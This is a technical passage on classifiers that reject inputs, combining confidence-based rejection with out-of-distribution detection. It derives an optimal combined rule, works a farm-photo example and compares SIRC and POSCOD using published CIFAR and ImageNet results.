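In the version with a minimum share, accepting more than ρ of the ordinary inputs gains nothing. Multiplying every a(x) by the same factor below 1 leaves the error rate among accepted inputs unchanged and accepts fewer outliers. We can therefore assume that the system accepts exactly ρ, so the error rate is Σ_x p_in(x) a(x) (1 − m(x)) divided by ρ. Multiplying the objective by ρ/(1 − α) gives

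Σ_x a(x) [p_in(x) (1 − m(x)) + b p_out(x)], with b = ρα / (1 − α)

Rejecting x removes its bracket from the sum and uses up p_in(x) of the ordinary inputs that the system may reject. As in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best inputs to reject are those that save the most per unit used. Dividing the bracket by p_in(x) gives the rule: reject x when

(1 − m(x)) + b / r(x) > τ

The threshold τ is the value at which the system accepts a share ρ of in-distribution inputs, breaking ties at random if necessary. Rejecting inputs where p_in(x) is zero does not lower this share, so the system should always reject them.

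The first term is the chance of mislabelling x if it is ordinary. The second is a penalty that grows with the density of outliers at x relative to that of ordinary inputs. If b is zero, only the first term remains, which gives Chow's rule. If b is very large, the second term dominates, and the rule ranks inputs by the density ratio alone. Franc and colleagues also prove the result for classifiers that don't always choose the best label, with the classifier's actual expected loss in place of 1 − m(x).

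With a limit on total rejections, rejecting x uses up its probability in the whole stream. Suppose ordinary inputs and outliers are equally common, and let w = α/(1 − α) be the cost of accepting an outlier when a wrong label costs 1. The saving per unit used is then proportional to the expected cost of answering, so the system should reject x when

q(x) (1 − m(x)) + w (1 − q(x)) > κ

where κ depends on the limit. Dividing by q(x) and rearranging gives the earlier rule again, with τ = κ and b = w − κ. A tighter limit raises κ and lowers b, because rejecting an outlier now uses up part of the allowance too. If w is less than κ, b is even negative, and the system should save its rejections for likely errors.

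In an appendix, Franc and colleagues object that there is no formula for b when the limit is on total rejections, and that finding b requires a clean sample of outliers. The objection is fair for their version of the problem, which combines a total limit with the error rate among accepted inputs. With Narasimhan and colleagues' objective, the expected cost above already gives the ranking. The system still needs estimates of q, m and the share of outliers in the stream, but it can set κ by counting its own rejections.

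### The rule on the farm

For the four types of photograph, the left-hand side of the rule is

- 0.05 + 0.10b for A (clear);
- 0.75 + 0.07b for B (ordinary but ambiguous);
- 0.10 + 2.20b for C (outlier resembling a known class);
- 0.60 + 12b for D (plain outlier).

The next table shows the results when the system must accept 70% of ordinary pictures, as in the earlier comparison of Chow's rule with the density ratio.

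| b | Corresponding α | Order of rejection | Errors among accepted ordinary pictures | Outliers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.013 | Below 0.02 | B, D, C, A | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.013 to 0.305 | 0.02 to 0.30 | D, B, C, A | 11.1% | 61.7% |
| 0.305 to 21 | 0.30 to 0.97 | D, C, B, A | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Above 21 | Above 0.97 | D, C, A, B | 35.0% | 94.0% |

The first row is Chow's rule and the last is the density-ratio rule. Both look like poor trade-offs compared with the rows next to them. Giving outliers even a small weight moves D to the front, which catches 60% more of the outliers and adds about one percentage point to the error rate. Compared with the row above it, the density-ratio rule adds ten percentage points to the error rate to catch another 0.3% of outliers, because it keeps B ahead of A even though both are almost always ordinary.

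### What the product and uniform-label scores are optimal for

The expected cost of answering equals w − q(x) [m(x) + w − 1]. Ranking inputs by expected cost is therefore the same as ranking them by the score

q(x) [m(x) + w − 1]

All three scores that come out of training with outliers are special or limiting cases of this score. With w = 1, it is the product score s2. With w = 1 − 1/K, it is q(x) [m(x) − 1/K], which ranks inputs in the same order as the uniform-label score s3. As w grows, differences in m affect the ranking less, and the ranking approaches that of s1.

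When inliers and outliers are equally common, a threshold on s2 is Chow's rule applied to the whole mixed stream, with any answer on an outlier counted as one error. A threshold on s3 is the same rule when outliers carry random labels. An answer on an outlier is then correct with probability 1/K, so accepting an outlier adds 1 − 1/K errors on average.

We can also see this from the thresholds. At threshold t, the two scores accept x when

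m(x) ≥ t + t / r(x) for s2, and m(x) ≥ t + (t − 1/K) / r(x) for s3.

Applying a threshold t to s2 or s3 gives a rule with the form of the combined rule, where τ = 1 − t. The value of b is t for s2 and t − 1/K for s3, so changing the threshold also changes b. This is exactly right when the constraint is a limit on total rejections, provided that w has the matching value. When the constraint is a minimum share of ordinary inputs to accept, it is right for only one α at each threshold. For example, if s2 needs a threshold of 0.6 to accept 95% of ordinary inputs, then b is 0.6, which is correct only when α is about 0.39.

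For other costs, s2 can be a poor choice. Suppose accepting an outlier on the farm counts as much as three errors, outliers make up half of the stream, and the system may reject 56.5% of it. The optimal rule rejects D and C. Its errors add 0.25 to the cost and its accepted outliers add 3 × 0.07, for a total of 0.46. The product score ranks C above B, so it rejects D, B and a third of C. This leaves fewer wrong labels but accepts 27% of outliers, for a total of about 0.85.

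Outlier exposure fixes w at 1 − 1/K, even if we think answering on an outlier is much worse than an ordinary mistake. With a background class or a separate discriminator, we can compute the score for the right w after training.

A classifier can also learn the combined rule directly. In an appendix, Narasimhan and colleagues describe a "coupled" loss with an extra label, "reject". Each ordinary input appears twice, with its own label at weight 1 and with "reject" at weight 1 − τ. Each outlier appears once, with "reject" at weight b. At the optimum, the probability of label k is proportional to p(k | x, in), and the probability of "reject" is proportional, by the same factor, to 1 − τ + b/r(x). "Reject" is therefore the most likely label when m(x) < 1 − τ + b/r(x), which is the combined rule. Setting both τ and b to 1 gives the ordinary background-class loss. The disadvantage is that the costs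 have to be chosen before training, whereas with separate estimates of m and r they can be chosen later.

### Multiplying the two kinds of evidence

The best-known earlier method for combined rejection is the Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), which Xia and Bouganis proposed in 2022. It takes the classifier's confidence and a second score z(x) that should be low for outliers, and multiplies two factors:

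(1 − m(x)) · [1 + exp(−k (z(x) − z₀))]

The rule rejects an input when the product is high. By default, z₀ is three standard deviations below the average of z on ordinary data, and k is one over the standard deviation. The second factor is therefore about 1.05 when z is at that average, 2 when z is three standard deviations below it, and 21 when z is six below.

Narasimhan and colleagues and Franc and colleagues both point out that SIRC can't be optimal, because it multiplies the two kinds of evidence and the optimal rule adds them. The difference is greatest when the classifier is certain. If m(x) = 1, the product is zero whatever z(x) is, so SIRC accepts the input ahead of nearly everything else. Suppose a picture of a wolf looks so much like a dog that m is 1, but such pictures are a hundred times as common among outliers as among ordinary inputs. With b = 0.5, the combined rule gives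 the picture a value of 50 and rejects it. Replacing SIRC's exponential factor with a different function of r would not help, because the product would still be zero.

SIRC nevertheless works well in practice, and its default constants may explain why. They keep the second factor close to 1 for most ordinary inputs, so SIRC orders those inputs almost as softmax confidence does, and a z that detects outliers badly usually does little damage. A sum lacks this protection, because b/r(x) is on the right scale only if r(x) estimates the density ratio.

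### With and without example outliers

Narasimhan and colleagues tested the combined rule in two forms. The classifier-only form uses softmax confidence for m and an existing detector score in place of r. The loss-based form trains a joint classifier and discriminator, using an unlabelled sample that contains outliers, and corrects the ratio for contamination.

The ordinary data were CIFAR-100, half of the test images were outliers, and α was 0.75, so accepting an outlier was penalized as much as three errors. The metric is the penalty per accepted image (0.25 for an error and 0.75 for an outlier), averaged over all rejection rates, so lower is better. Even a perfect detector with a perfect classifier would score about 0.115, because outliers remain among the accepted images until the system has rejected half of the test images.

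The table shows part of the results. In these results, SIRC and the classifier-only rule both use the "residual" score, which measures how much of an image's features lie outside the directions that ordinary images mainly occupy. Places and the two versions of LSUN contain scene photographs.

| Method | Training outliers | House numbers | Places | LSUN | LSUN, resized | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
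| Softmax confidence | None | 0.307 | 0.338 | 0.323 | 0.388 | 0.344 |
| SIRC | None | 0.258 | 0.333 | 0.289 | 0.383 | 0.311 |
| Combined rule, classifier-only | None | 0.205 | 0.324 | 0.240 | 0.321 | 0.264 |
| Combined rule, loss-based | Web images | 0.289 | 0.305 | 0.243 | 0.187 | 0.249 |
| Combined rule, loss-based | OpenImages | 0.315 | 0.182 | 0.267 | 0.186 | 0.292 |
| Combined rule, loss-based | Same as test | 0.221 | 0.199 | 0.209 | 0.215 | 0.218 |

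When the training outliers came from the test dataset, the loss-based form did best on five of six outlier sets (the sixth, OpenImages, is not in the table). When they came from elsewhere, a classifier-only form did best on three of five, whichever training sample the loss-based form used. On textures, the best classifier-only form was the version with a different detector score, at 0.245. Narasimhan and colleagues think the mismatch between training and test outliers led to poor estimates of the density ratio, as the theory would suggest.

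But the matched and mismatched experiments also differed in the proportion of outliers in the unlabelled sample, which was 10% in the matched case and 90% in the mismatched one. This may be why training on OpenImages gave a better result on Places (0.182) than training on Places itself (0.199). Training on many roughly suitable outliers can apparently help more than training on a few of exactly the right kind.

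One baseline in the experiments gives some idea of how much the rule itself contributes. It trains with the joint loss of Bitterwolf and colleagues and, as Narasimhan and colleagues describe it, rejects on the discriminator's output alone. With matched outliers, the combined rule lowered the cost relative to this baseline by 0.014 to 0.021 on all six sets. A small gain makes sense with w = 3, because the ideal score is then q(x) [m(x) + 2]. The second factor can't vary by more than about half, so the score depends mostly on q.

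On ImageNet, where the methods had no training outliers, the combined rule's performance depended on the stand-in for r. With the residual score, the rule did best on five of eight outlier sets. With a score based on the total size of an image's features, it did worse than plain softmax confidence on all eight, and worse than SIRC with the same score. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the excess loss is at most four times the sum of two average errors, one in the label probabilities and one in q. This guarantee is useful only if the detector score comes close to estimating the density ratio, and nothing in the design of these scores ensures that.

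### Learning the ratio with POSCOD

Franc and colleagues prove that ordinary data alone are not, in general, enough to learn the optimal rule, so their method, POSCOD, also uses an unlabelled mixture of ordinary inputs and outliers. POSCOD keeps an already trained classifier and uses its softmax confidence for m. It then trains a single extra output, with the corrected sigmoid, to separate the labelled sample from the unlabelled one. The formula for b gives the relative weight of the two terms, and POSCOD sets the threshold using a sample of ordinary data.

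Contamination of the mixture does little harm to this rule. It turns 1/r(x) into c + (1 − c)/r(x), where c is the ordinary share, and the added constant c only shifts the threshold. Misjudging c therefore only multiplies b by a constant. On the farm, the order D, C, B, A holds for any b from 0.305 to 21, so even a large mistake could leave the decisions unchanged. The negative ratios that put B last in the earlier example also cause no problem, because the rule uses 1/r.

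Franc and colleagues evaluate a method by its cost in the minimum-share version of the problem, averaged over all values of ρ. For a single score with α = 0.5, this is the average of two more familiar numbers, the mean error rate among accepted inputs and one minus the AUROC. These are the results with ImageNet as the ordinary data, where half of the unlabelled training mixture consisted of outliers:

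| Score | SSB-Hard | NINCO | Plants | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 17.43% | 13.50% | 9.27% | 12.26% | 11.05% |
| Learned density ratio | 14.25% | 16.67% | 12.70% | 13.19% | 15.65% |
| SIRC with both | 14.27% | 12.67% | 8.02% | 10.50% | 9.75% |
| Combined rule with both (POSCOD) | 6.37% | 7.44% | 4.16% | 4.38% | 6.48% |

SSB-Hard and NINCO contain categories that are especially hard to distinguish from ImageNet's. The learned ratio does badly alone because it is a poor guide to which ordinary images the classifier will mislabel. A perfect outlier detector that ranked ordinary images at random would still have a loss of half the classifier's error rate, or 12.5% if the classifier were wrong a quarter of the time. Adding softmax confidence fixes this. A perfect outlier detector combined with this classifier's confidence would have a loss of about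 3.5%, and POSCOD comes close to that on plants and textures.

The gap between SIRC and POSCOD is partly due to SIRC's default constants. When Franc and colleagues chose the constants using the test data, SIRC's cost on SSB-Hard fell from 14.27% to 8.63%, while the combined rule's fell only from 6.37% to 5.88%. With a ratio learned from clean outliers and constants tuned the same way, SIRC did slightly better than the combined rule on NINCO (6.61% against 6.67%), which couldn't happen if the estimates of m and r were exact.

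The combined rule can do worse than the alternatives when an older detector score replaces the learned ratio. With the total size of the features as the score, its loss on SSB-Hard was 32.11%, compared with 17.21% for SIRC and 17.43% for softmax confidence alone. Narasimhan and colleagues encountered the same weakness on ImageNet. Franc and colleagues therefore claim state-of-the-art results only when the rule has reasonable estimates of both quantities.

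All the POSCOD results are for matched outliers. In the ImageNet experiments, Franc and colleagues trained on one half of each outlier dataset and tested on the other. The mismatched experiments of Narasimhan and colleagues suggest that the advantage would be smaller if later outliers differed from those used in training.

Even with matched outliers, POSCOD doesn't always do best. At α = 0.1, SIRC had a lower cost on NINCO (8.10% against 8.32%) and nearly the same cost on SSB-Hard. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, POSCOD's cost was 8.93%, while a nearest-neighbour score reached 5.41% without training outliers. The problem here seems to be learning the ratio from a contaminated sample, because the combined rule reached 3.66% with a ratio learned from clean outliers.

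Rare outliers make that problem worse. When they made up only 10% of the unlabelled ImageNet mixture, the combined rule's cost on SSB-Hard was 17.20%, barely below that of softmax confidence, and it beat the best combination of older scores on only two of the five datasets. At 40%, it beat that combination on all five. (These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the ones for a mixture with 50% outliers match those that Franc and colleagues report elsewhere for constants tuned on the test data.) A sample recorded during deployment will often contain far fewer than 10% outliers, and Franc and colleagues expect the method to fail as the share approaches zero.
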